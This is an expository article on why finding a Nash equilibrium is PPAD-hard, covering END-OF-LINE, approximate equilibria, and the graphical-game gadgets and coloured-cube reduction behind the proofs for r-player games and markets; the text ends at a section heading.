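# How the PPAD-hardness of Nash equilibrium extends to r-player games, graphical games and Arrow-Debreu markets

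## Nash equilibrium, the class PPAD and hardness reductions

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can profit by switching alone. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one if the players may randomise, but his proof gives no fast way to find it. In 2005 and 2006 several computer scientists proved that finding an equilibrium is complete for a complexity class called PPAD, even with two players, so a fast general method is unlikely. The problem is also PPAD-hard for games with any larger fixed number of players, for graphical games (in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours) and for the market model of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, in which prices have to balance supply and demand. The proofs use reductions, which would turn a fast algorithm for the new problem into a fast algorithm for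 one already believed hard.

The difficulty of computing an equilibrium matters to economists because they use equilibrium to predict behaviour. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) write in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market."

### Games, mixed strategies and an example

A finite game has r players, each with a finite set of actions, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The game's normal form is the full table of these payoffs, which has r·nʳ entries if each player has n actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. The players randomise independently, and each aims to maximise their expected payoff. A profile of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.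 Most of the proofs use an equivalent condition: no player puts positive probability on an action when another action has a higher expected payoff.

*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) uses the stag hunt as an example. Two players each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which takes only one. The row player's payoff is listed first.

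| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 8, 8 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the column player hunts the stag with probability q. The row player then expects a payoff of 8q from the stag and 1 from the hare, so the stag is better when q > 1/8, the hare is better when q < 1/8, and the row player is indifferent when q = 1/8. The game is symmetric, so the same holds with the roles exchanged. There are therefore three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt the hare, or each hunts the stag with probability 1/8. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent. The hardness proofs use this link to make one player's probability depend on another's.

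*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) explains that linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Linear programming also finds an equilibrium in a general two-player game if the supports, the sets of actions that each player uses with positive probability, are known. The remaining problem is to find the right supports, and there are exponentially many pairs to try.

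### Why NP-hardness does not fit

The usual way to prove that a problem is hard does not work for Nash equilibria. That method shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would also solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is complete for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the method fails because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

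A reduction from satisfiability to the search for an equilibrium would imply that NP = coNP, which complexity theorists think almost as unlikely as P = NP. Goldberg retells the argument, which is due to Nimrod Megiddo. Such a reduction would turn every formula into a game, and every equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists. The game built from an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, and anyone given that equilibrium could check it and translate it into the verdict. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short certificate of its unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP.

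The argument depends on the guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Without that guarantee, the problem does become NP-complete, for instance when the equilibrium must give a player at least a stated payoff.

Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined TFNP, the class of search problems in which every instance has a solution and solutions are easy to check. No procedure can decide whether a given program defines such a problem, and classes with that defect tend to have no complete problems. Papadimitriou addressed this by grouping the problems according to the reason their solutions exist.

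### END-OF-LINE and PPAD

For Nash equilibria, the reason a solution must exist is a fact about directed graphs. If every vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated vertices. A path has two ends, so a graph with one known end of a path must contain another.

Finding the other end is trivial when the graph fits on paper. END-OF-LINE makes it hard by describing an enormous graph through two small circuits. The vertices are all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A circuit S proposes a successor for each string and a circuit P proposes a predecessor, and the graph has an edge from x to y exactly when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. The all-zero string 0ⁿ comes with a successor proposal and no predecessor: P(0ⁿ) = 0ⁿ ≠ S(0ⁿ). The task is to find a string x such that

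P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x with x ≠ 0ⁿ.

The left-hand condition holds at the last vertex of a path, and the right-hand condition holds at the first vertex of any path other than the given one. Take n = 2 and let the path run from 00 to 10 to 01, with 11 isolated. Then S(00) = 10 and S(10) = 01, while S maps 01 and 11 to themselves; P(10) = 00 and P(01) = 10, while P maps 00 and 11 to themselves. Since P(S(01)) = P(01) = 10 ≠ 01, the vertex 01 is a solution, and it is the only one. With n = 200 the circuits may still be small, but following the path could take about 2²⁰⁰ steps.

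PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of search problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if END-OF-LINE reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A solution to END-OF-LINE may be any end of a path other than the given starting vertex. Requiring the last vertex of a path instead gives a different class, PPADS, which appears to be larger.

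Nobody has proved that PPAD contains hard problems. Such a proof would imply P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make every problem in PPAD easy. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness, partly because researchers have found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands for NP. There is still reasonable evidence that PPAD is hard. END-OF-LINE allows arbitrary circuits, which seem hard to analyze. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that an algorithm which can only evaluate a function at chosen points needs exponentially many evaluations to find an approximate fixed point, even in two dimensions. Cryptographers have since based PPAD-hardness on cryptographic assumptions. One example, cited in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026), is a 2022 paper by Bitansky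 and colleagues, *PPAD is as hard as LWE and iterated squaring*. LWE ("learning with errors") is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random noise.

### Two meanings of "approximately in equilibrium"

A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but a game with three or more players may not. Nash's own paper contains a three-player poker game with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so no computer can write them out as fractions, however long it runs. To cover any number of players, researchers therefore define the problem as finding an approximate equilibrium, for which two notions are in use.

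In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of that player's best response. Terminology varies in the literature. Daskalakis and colleagues, and later Goldberg, use "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the well-supported notion.

The stag hunt shows the difference between an ε-Nash equilibrium and a well-supported one. Dividing its payoffs by 8 puts them between 0 and 1. If the column player always hunts the hare, the row player gets 0.125 from hunting the hare and 0 from hunting the stag. A row player who hunts the stag with probability 0.01 and the hare with probability 0.99 therefore loses 0.01 × 0.125 = 0.00125 in expectation. The column player is already playing a best response, so this is a 0.00125-Nash equilibrium. It is well-supported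 only for ε of at least 0.125, a hundred times larger, because that condition counts the full loss from hunting the stag, however rarely the row player does it.

Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium. In the other direction, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, gave a polynomial-time procedure that turns any ε²/8-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 into an ε-well-supported one. An action is bad if its expected payoff is at least ε/2 below that of a best response. Moving all the probability from bad actions to a best response would gain the player at least ε/2 times that probability, and the player cannot gain more than ε²/8, so bad actions carry at most ε/4 of the probability. The procedure deletes them and scales up the remaining probabilities. This shifts the expected payoff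 of each of the opponent's actions by at most ε/4, and hence the gap between any two actions by at most ε/2, so actions that were within ε/2 of the best remain within ε. Applied to the stag hunt profile with ε = 0.1, for which ε²/8 is exactly 0.00125, the procedure deletes the stag and leaves both players hunting hare, which is an exact equilibrium.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved a similar lemma for r players. Their procedure turns an ε-Nash equilibrium into a well-supported one with error √ε·(√ε + 1 + 4(r−1)u), where u is the largest payoff. With r and u fixed, the error is again on the order of √ε.

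### Three scales of error

A hardness result rules out more when it holds for larger ε. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, and each player has n actions.

Daskalakis and colleagues define the problem's input as a game and a whole number A written in binary, and they require an answer with error at most 1/A. An error of 2⁻ⁿ therefore takes only about n binary digits to specify. Hardness at such exponentially small errors excludes algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the game and in log(1/ε), the number of correct digits. An algorithm that is fast at moderate accuracy and slow at high accuracy could still exist.

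Hardness at inverse-polynomial error, where ε = n⁻ᶜ for n actions and a constant c > 0, also rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which would reach any ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. At ε = n⁻ᶜ, 1/ε is nᶜ, so an FPTAS would run in time polynomial in n. Chen and colleagues proved that finding an n⁻ᶜ-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete for every c > 0, so an FPTAS exists only if every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. The value of c is unimportant because one can pad a game with useless actions. If the number of actions grows from n to N = nᵏ, an error of n⁻ᶜ becomes N^(−c/k).

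A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) only has to run in time polynomial in the input size for each fixed ε, so its running time may be something like n^(1/ε). Ruling one out requires hardness at a constant ε. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log n)/ε² actions, so exhaustive search finds one in time n^(O(log n/ε²)). For constant ε this is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. Chen, Deng and Teng noted in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that if the constant-error problem were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would have an n^(O(log n)) algorithm, so hardness at constant ε for two-player games has to take a form other than PPAD-completeness.

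*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) therefore starts from a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, under which END-OF-LINE with circuits of size n takes time close to 2ⁿ. Under this assumption, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a game with N actions per player requires time N^(log^(1−o(1)) N), where the o(1) term goes to zero as N grows. This bound nearly matches the running time of the Lipton–Markakis–Mehta algorithm and rules out a PTAS. The proof encodes an END-OF-LINE instance of size n in a game with about 2^√n actions, which is too large for a polynomial-time reduction but just small enough to give a quasi-polynomial bound.

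A year earlier *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), by Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, had derived a bound of this kind from the same hypothesis and a conjecture called PCP for PPAD, which concerns equilibria in which a small fraction of the players may do badly. In a September 2026 preprint, OpenAI announced a proof of that conjecture in its original form. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites the preprint, while *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes the announcement but keeps the conjecture as a hypothesis. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, covered the range between the constant and inverse-polynomial scales. Under the conjecture and ETH for PPAD, the exponent (log n)/ε² is essentially the best possible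 for every ε that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If OpenAI's proof is correct, this result assumes only ETH for PPAD.

The limit applies only when the number of players is fixed. In games with many players, finding an approximate equilibrium with constant error is already PPAD-hard. These results hold for both notions of approximation, because taking a square root keeps an exponentially small error exponentially small, an inverse-polynomial error inverse-polynomial, and a constant error constant.

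### What a reduction has to preserve

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a pair of polynomial-time maps, f and g. The map f turns each instance of A into an instance of B, and g turns every solution of that new instance back into a solution of the original. To prove B hard, one reduces a problem already believed hard to B. The most difficult part is making g work for every solution, because a game may have many equilibria and an algorithm may return any of them.

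The new instance must also have a solution for g to translate. Nash's theorem guarantees one for games, but a market may have no equilibrium, so a reduction to markets must build only instances that have one. The new instance must have polynomial size. Writing a graphical game with m players and two actions each as a normal-form table, for example, would take m·2ᵐ entries. The range of ε for which hardness carries over depends on how much g increases the error. If g turns an ε-approximate solution of B into a solution of A whose error is larger by a polynomial factor, hardness carries over for inverse-polynomial ε, but if the factor is exponential, it carries over only for exponentially small ε.

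A small reduction in Goldberg's survey illustrates these demands by turning an arbitrary two-player game G into a symmetric one, in which both players have the same options. The reduction first adds a constant to all payoffs of G to make them positive, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. In the new game, each player may choose any row or column of G. If one chooses a row and the other a column, they receive the payoffs of G's row player and column player respectively. Otherwise, both get zero.

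The new table is only four times as large, and an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem. The players cannot both always choose rows, since each would earn zero and would gain by switching to a column. For the same reason, they cannot both always choose columns. So one player uses rows with positive probability while the other uses columns with positive probability. Rescaling those two parts so that each sums to 1 gives an equilibrium of G. Rescaling preserves best responses because it multiplies the expected payoffs of all a player's rows by the same factor, and likewise for the columns.

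That common factor matters for approximate equilibria. If the column role comes up with probability only 0.01, a payoff gap of 1 in G becomes a gap of 0.01 in the new game, so a small error there can hide a large one in G. The exact argument shows only that the probabilities are positive, but g needs a lower bound on them. Rescaling the payoffs of G to lie between 1/2 and 1 gives one. Suppose player 2 chooses columns at least half the time, and player 1 chooses rows with probability p. Columns then pay player 2 at most p, and rows pay at least (1−p)/2. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, player 2 can use columns only if p ≥ (1−p)/2 − ε, which gives p ≥ 1/3 − 2ε/3, or at least 1/4 when ε ≤ 1/8. If player 2 chooses rows more often, the same calculation works with the roles exchanged. The error therefore grows at most fourfold, or eightfold if the payoffs originally ranged from 0 to 1 and the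 error is measured on that scale, and the reduction works at every scale.

### Why completeness needs membership

A reduction from END-OF-LINE to a problem shows that the problem is at least as hard as everything in PPAD, but it could be much harder. Finding an *exact* equilibrium of a three-player game seems to be much harder, and belongs with a class called FIXP, which covers exact fixed points that may be irrational. A reduction in the opposite direction, from a problem to END-OF-LINE, shows that the problem is in PPAD and therefore no harder than END-OF-LINE.

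For approximate equilibria of r-player games, Daskalakis and colleagues built an END-OF-LINE graph whose vertices are tiny simplices, the higher-dimensional analogues of triangles, that together fill the space of mixed-strategy profiles. They labelled each corner of a simplex with a player and an action, chosen according to how the function in Nash's own proof moves that point. From a known starting simplex, a pivoting rule of van der Laan and Talman leads through neighbouring simplices, with at most one way forward and one way back at each step. Every end of a path other than the starting simplex is a simplex whose points are all ε-Nash equilibria. Each simplex can be named using a number of bits polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/ε), so the construction works even for exponentially small ε.

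Finding an approximate equilibrium of an r-player game is in PPAD, and finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games would also give one for approximate equilibria of r-player games.

### The order of the proofs

Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1991 and proved several fixed-point problems complete for it, including a discrete version of Brouwer's theorem, on which Nash's proof rests. He defined the class mainly with Nash equilibria in mind, but the PPAD-completeness of finding one remained a conjecture for more than a decade. *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005), a report of 27 September 2005, proved it for games with four or more players. The proof reduces Brouwer's problem in three dimensions to a graphical game in which each player has at most three neighbours,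 then reduces that game to a four-player one using earlier work by Goldberg and Papadimitriou. Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon extended the result to three-player games.

Within months of the proofs for three and four players, Chen and Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two-player games too. Many had expected these games to be easier because they have rational equilibria, techniques close to linear programming apply to them, and a colouring step in the earlier proofs fails for two players. Chen and Deng's proof bypassed graphical games and worked directly with generalized circuits, networks of approximate arithmetic gates whose wires may form loops. Daskalakis and colleagues later showed that a modest change to their own construction gives the same result. Chen, Deng and Teng then extended the hardness from exponentially small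 errors to inverse-polynomial ones.

Yinyu Ye had found a correspondence between equilibria of two-player games and equilibria of certain markets whose traders want goods in fixed proportions. Chen and colleagues combined this correspondence with their two-player theorem to show, as a corollary, that computing Arrow-Debreu equilibria is PPAD-hard. Soon after, Huang and Teng extended the hardness of inverse-polynomial approximation to markets.

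## How a graphical game carries out arithmetic

The first proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard used graphical games, which Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001 to describe games with many players compactly. Each player is a vertex of a graph, and each player's payoff table covers only their own actions and those of their neighbours. With two actions each and at most three neighbours, a table has at most 2⁴ = 16 entries, so a game with 100 players takes at most 1,600 numbers, compared with more than 10³² in normal form.

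A graphical game is a finite game, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The payoff of player w may depend on what a neighbour x does while x's payoff does not depend on w, which makes it possible to build a game that behaves like a circuit. In this game, every player has two actions, 0 and 1, and represents a number between 0 and 1, its probability of playing 1. Small groups of players, called gadgets, have payoffs that force these numbers to obey an arithmetic rule in every equilibrium.

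Daskalakis and colleagues turned END-OF-LINE into a graphical game. They encoded the path in a colouring of a cube, built a circuit whose solutions reveal where the path ends, and replaced each gate of the circuit with a gadget.

### Hiding the path in a coloured cube

Cut the unit cube into 2³ⁿ cubelets of side 2⁻ⁿ. A circuit C takes the position of a cubelet and returns one of four colours. Each colour stands for a tiny displacement, with α = 2⁻²ⁿ:

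| Colour | Displacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | (α, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, α, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, α) |
| 0 | (−α, −α, −α) |

A continuous function can be defined on the cube by moving the centre of each cubelet by its colour's displacement and interpolating between the centres. The cubelets along the outside have prescribed colours that push points inward, so the function maps the cube to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point, which is a point that it does not move.

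Only colour 0 lowers the coordinates, and it lowers all three. Colour 1 is the only one that raises the first coordinate, colour 2 the second and colour 3 the third. The displacements can therefore cancel only where all four colours are present, so a fixed point can lie only near a corner where cubelets of all four colours meet. Finding such a corner is the discrete version of Brouwer's problem, and Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result, guarantees that one exists.

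To encode an END-OF-LINE graph, Daskalakis and colleagues fill the cube with colour 0 and run a thread through it that follows the graph's paths. Each string on a path gets two short segments of thread near two edges of the cube, and each edge of the graph becomes a series of straight pieces that link the segments of its two strings. Four cubelets surround every piece of thread, with two in colour 3, one in colour 1 and one in colour 2. These three colours separate the thread from colour 0, which touches it only where it stops. All four colours therefore meet exactly at the ends of paths, other than the known starting point. There the thread begins in a corner of the cube, where the prescribed colours 1, 2 and 3 already surround it.

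The circuit C stays small because, to colour a cubelet, it only has to check whether a piece of thread passes by, which takes a few calls to the successor and predecessor circuits S and P. In three dimensions the pieces of thread can avoid one another. In the plane they would have to cross, so the two-dimensional version of the proof needs a crossover gadget, which Goldberg describes. Where two strips would cross, the gadget reconnects them so that they turn away from each other, which changes the paths but creates no new ends.

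### Circuits whose wires form loops

An ordinary circuit computes outputs from inputs. A generalized circuit has no inputs, and its wires may form cycles. Every wire carries a number in [0,1], and a solution is any assignment of numbers that satisfies all the gates at once. Farina (2024), in *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part II)*, lists six gates:

| Gate | Output |
|---|---|
| Constant a | a |
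| Copy | x |
| Scaling by a | ax, cut off at 1 |
| Addition | min(x + y, 1) |
| Subtraction | max(x − y, 0) |
| Comparison | 1 if x > y, 0 if x < y, any number in [0,1] if x = y |

A small example has three wires, a, b and c. A constant gate sets a = 1/2, and a copy gate sets c = b. A comparison gate sets b = 1 if a > c and b = 0 if a < c, and allows b to take any value if a = c. If c were below 1/2, the gates would force c = 1, and if c were above 1/2, they would force c = 0. The only solution is therefore a = b = c = 1/2.

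Loops of this kind let a circuit express a fixed-point equation. The circuit computes f(x) from the wire x and feeds the result back into x, so every solution has f(x) = x. In the approximate version of the problem, each gate's output may be off by up to ε.

### The addition gadget

The addition gadget has four players. Players x and y supply the inputs, z gives the output, and w is auxiliary. Each letter also stands for the probability that the player plays 1. The payoffs of x and y do not depend on w or z but may depend on anything else in the game.

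If w plays 0, w's payoff depends on x and y:

| | y plays 0 | y plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x plays 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **x plays 1** | 1 | 2 |

If w plays 1, w's payoff depends on z alone:

| z plays 0 | z plays 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |

The output player z earns 1 for choosing a different action from w:

| | w plays 0 | w plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **z plays 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **z plays 1** | 1 | 0 |

When w plays 0, its expected payoff is x + y, the expected number of inputs that play 1. When w plays 1, its expected payoff is z. So w in effect compares x + y with z, and z moves toward x + y.

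In every Nash equilibrium, z = min(x + y, 1). Suppose first that z is larger than this minimum. Since z cannot exceed 1, the minimum must be x + y, so z > x + y. Player w then strictly prefers action 1, and player z, who wants to differ from w, plays 0 for certain. But then z = 0, which is not larger than x + y. Suppose instead that z is smaller than the minimum. Then z < x + y, so w plays 0 and z plays 1 for certain. That makes z = 1, which contradicts z < 1.

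If x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, player w expects 0.8 from action 0 and z from action 1. At z = 0.9, w would play 1 and z's best response would be 0. At z = 0.7, w would play 0 and z's best response would be 1. The only stable value is z = 0.8, where w is indifferent. Player z mixes only if z is indifferent too, so w must play each action with probability 1/2. If x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, the sum is 1.3. Player w can earn at most 1 from action 1, so w plays 0 and z plays 1 for certain, which gives the output of 1 that the cut-off requires.

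Now suppose the equilibrium is only ε-well-supported, with ε = 0.02. For x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, player w may use both actions as long as their expected payoffs differ by at most 0.02, so z can be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.82. If z were 0.83, the payoffs would differ by 0.03, so w would have to play 1 for certain and z would fall to 0. In general, the output is min(x + y, 1) ± ε. The payoffs here go up to 2. Rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 halves ε to 0.01 but leaves the output error at 0.02, which is twice the new ε.

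The proof uses the well-supported condition at the step where w must play the better action with probability 1. A plain ε-Nash equilibrium must first be converted as described earlier, and the error from that conversion grew with the number of players. In a graphical game, only a player's neighbours, among the other players, affect its payoff. When every player has a bounded number of neighbours, the error therefore depends on that bound and not on the size of the game.

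### Copying, scaling, subtracting and multiplying

The other arithmetic gadgets keep the same two players, w and z, and change only what w earns from action 0. The output is x when that expected payoff is x, min(ax, 1) when it is ax, and a when it is a constant a. For subtraction, w earns 1 from action 0 if only x plays 1 and loses 1 if only y does, so the expected payoff is x − y. When x − y is negative, w prefers action 1 for any positive z, which pushes z to 0, so the output is max(x − y, 0). Each gadget has error at most ε.

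A graphical game can also multiply two variables. If player w earns 1 from action 0 only when x and y both play 1, the expected payoff from that action is xy, because the players randomise independently. Unlike x + y, this payoff cannot be split into one part that depends on x and another that depends on y. The hardness proof only needs to multiply a variable by a constant, so Daskalakis and colleagues could leave this gadget out when they adapted the construction to two-player games. Including it can make exact solutions irrational. For example, a loop that compares x·x with 1/2 and feeds the answer back into x has x = 1/√2 as its only solution.

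Errors build up in a chain of arithmetic gadgets. After k additions, the result may be off by about kε, and scaling by a factor above 1 magnifies any error in the input. Rubinstein (2016) points out in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that long chains of logic gates accumulate no error if their inputs are unambiguous bits. In the OR gadget, player c earns 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, c earns 1 if at least one of the two inputs plays 1, and nothing otherwise. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the better action is ahead by 1/2, so for any ε below 1/2 player c plays the correct bit with certainty. AND and NOT work similarly.

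### Why no perfect comparison gadget exists

The addition gadget needs the auxiliary player because a single player cannot reliably hold an intermediate value. A player's expected payoff from each action depends only on the other players' strategies, so a player who is not indifferent between the two actions, to within ε, plays 0 or 1 with certainty. A comparison gadget needs this behaviour. Suppose player d's expected payoff is x for playing 1 and y for playing 0. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, d plays 1 with certainty if x > y + ε and 0 with certainty if x < y − ε.

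If x and y are within ε of each other, both of d's actions are acceptable, and d may play 1 with any probability. Daskalakis and colleagues call this comparator brittle and show that no other design can remove the defect. Suppose some gadget always gave 0 on ties and were used in the three-wire circuit above, in which c is a copy of the answer to "is 1/2 greater than c?". As before, c cannot be below or above 1/2. At c = 1/2 there is a tie, so the gadget gives 0 and c would have to be 0. The game would then have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. If the gadget gave some other fixed value t on ties, the same contradiction would follow after replacing the threshold 1/2 with any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 other than t.

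The arbitrary output is harmless in some uses. To find the larger of x and y, one can compute dx + (1 − d)y, where d is the output of the comparison. When x = y, the result does not depend on d. Daskalakis and colleagues build a maximum gadget this way, with an error of at most 4ε.

A tie in a comparison causes trouble when the circuit has to convert a number into bits. The circuit C from the colouring takes the position of a cubelet in binary, whereas the game represents a point of the cube by three players whose probabilities are its coordinates. To extract the bits of x, the game compares x with 1/2, subtracts 1/2 if the answer is 1, compares the remainder with 1/4, and so on. With n = 3 bits and x = 0.8, the comparisons give 1, 1 and 0, which is 6 in binary, and 0.8 lies in the interval from 6/8 to 7/8. With x = 0.75, the first comparison gives 1 and leaves 0.25, so the second is a tie.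 Suppose the tie gives 0.4. The remainder is then 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is above 1/8, so the third comparison gives 1. The result is 1, 0.4, 1, which does not correspond to any cubelet.

Each bit adds at most 3ε to the error of the remainder, so the extraction works if x is more than 3nε away from every multiple of 2⁻ⁿ. It can fail close to a wall between two cubelets. The logic gates that simulate C then have inputs that are not bits, and their outputs can be anything. For example, the function should move a point on the wall between two cubelets of colour 1, so there should be no equilibrium there. But the meaningless outputs might add up to a displacement of zero, and the game would then have an equilibrium that corresponds to no solution.

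### Averaging over nearby points

Daskalakis and colleagues fix this by evaluating the colouring at many points around (x, y, z) and averaging the displacements. They shift each coordinate by every multiple of α from −20α to 20α, which gives 41³ = 68,921 sample points. They also set ε = α², so the zone around each wall where the extraction can fail, which is 6nε wide, is much narrower than the distance α between neighbouring samples. The samples span 40α in each coordinate, much less than the width of a cubelet. At most one of the 41 values of x can therefore fall into such a zone, and likewise for y and z. Each such value makes one slice of 41² = 1,681 samples unreliable, so at most 5,043 samples are unreliable and at least 63,878 are correct.

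The game then computes the average displacement and feeds it back into the coordinates. In the first coordinate, gadgets force x to equal a copy of x, plus the average upward shift, minus the average downward shift. Every addition is cut off at 1, and adding tens of thousands of bits directly would reach that limit almost at once, so the game multiplies each bit by α/68,921 before adding.

In an equilibrium the average displacement must be almost exactly zero, since otherwise x would not equal itself plus the displacement. The unreliable samples can shift the total by at most 5,043α in any coordinate, so the correct samples must cancel to within about that amount. This requires all four colours to occur among them. If colour 1 were missing, nothing would offset colour 0 in the first coordinate, so colour 0 could occur only about 5,043 times. The other 58,000 or more correct samples would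 have colour 2 or 3, and one of these colours would occur more than 29,000 times. The correct samples would then total at least 24,000α in that colour's coordinate, far more than the unreliable samples could offset. The same argument applies if colour 2 or 3 is missing. If colour 0 were missing, one of the other three colours would occur more than 21,000 times with nothing to offset it.

All four colours therefore occur within a region far smaller than a cubelet, and the cubelets touching this region share a corner. That corner is a solution of the discrete Brouwer problem, and its position identifies the end of a path in the original graph. Translating an equilibrium back only requires checking the corners of the cubelet given by the first n binary digits of the three coordinate players' probabilities. Points within 21α of the outside of the cube need a separate argument, because the cut-offs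 at 0 and 1 interfere there. Near a face at least one colour is absent, and a similar count shows that no equilibrium lies there.

With α = 2⁻²ⁿ, the permitted error is ε = 2⁻⁴ⁿ, which is about 10⁻¹² for n = 10. The error is this small because a three-dimensional cube can hold exponentially many cubelets only if they have exponentially short sides. Chen, Deng and Teng reached inverse-polynomial ε by using a cube whose number of dimensions is proportional to n, so that its cubelets can have constant side length. Goldberg explains that they repeatedly fold the grid into additional dimensions, and each fold shortens one side by a constant factor.

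In n dimensions, averaging over a full grid of nearby points is no longer possible, because 41 shifts in each dimension would give 41ⁿ samples. Chen, Deng and Teng instead sample along a diagonal, adding the same small amount to every coordinate. Each coordinate can still bring a few samples close to a wall, so the number of samples must well exceed the number of dimensions. All of these samples must also fit close to the original point, which is why ε must be polynomially small. Rubinstein later used a different function, whose displacement near the meeting of two or more walls is almost the same in every adjoining cubelet, so the circuit does not need to determine which of those cubelets contains the point. Elsewhere only one wall can cause trouble, so a constant number of samples is enough. This helped to extend the hardness to a constant ε.

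### The theorem and its restrictions

Finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of a graphical game is PPAD-complete even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for exponentially small ε. It remains true for inverse-polynomial ε with payoffs restricted to 0, 1 and 2. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) uses the latter result as the starting point for further reductions. Hardness follows from the construction above, and membership in PPAD from a reduction to games with a fixed number of players.

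Two actions are enough because each player has to represent only one number. The limit of three neighbours comes from addition, where w's payoff depends on x, y and z. The output player z already has w as a neighbour, so it can feed at most two more gadgets. A coordinate of the point (x, y, z) has to feed far more than two, since the game evaluates the colouring at tens of thousands of samples. A binary tree of copy gadgets, in which each copy feeds two more, supplies enough copies without giving any player more than three neighbours. The tree lengthens the chain of gadgets and adds a little error. The output player of a comparison or a logic gate already has two inputs as neighbours, so it can feed only one gadget, which is a copy gadget. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-action graphical games in which every player has at most two neighbours, so the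 limit cannot go lower.

The payoffs can all be 0, 1 or 2, even though the construction uses constants as small as α. If w earns 2 instead of 1 when both w and z play 1, then w compares x with 2z, and the output is x/2. A chain of 2n such gadgets can therefore scale a number by 2⁻²ⁿ. Subtraction uses a payoff of −1, but adding 1 to all of w's payoffs removes it without changing which action is better. Doubling all the payoffs in the OR and AND gadgets turns their payoff of 1/2 into 1.

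A small change to the construction's logic gates makes every player's expected payoff a sum of separate contributions, one from each neighbour. Such games are called polymatrix games, and this form allows the hardness to extend to two-player games. In the OR gate, for example, the player earns half the sum of the two inputs for playing 1 and 1/4 for playing 0. Playing 1 therefore earns 1/2 if exactly one input plays 1 and 0 if neither does, so the gate still gives the right bit for ε below 1/4.

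## From a graphical game to four, three and two players

The graphical game that encodes END-OF-LINE needs more players as the instance grows, so it does not yet show that games with four, three or two players are hard. Writing out its normal form does not help, because the table would be exponentially large. Daskalakis and colleagues instead use a few new players, called representatives, who each act for a group of players from the graph. Each action of a representative specifies one member of its group and an action for that member. If four representatives each act for 25 players with two actions each, every representative has 50 actions and the table has 4 · 50⁴ = 25 million entries. For any fixed number of representatives, the size of the table is polynomial in the size of the graph.

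### Colouring the graph

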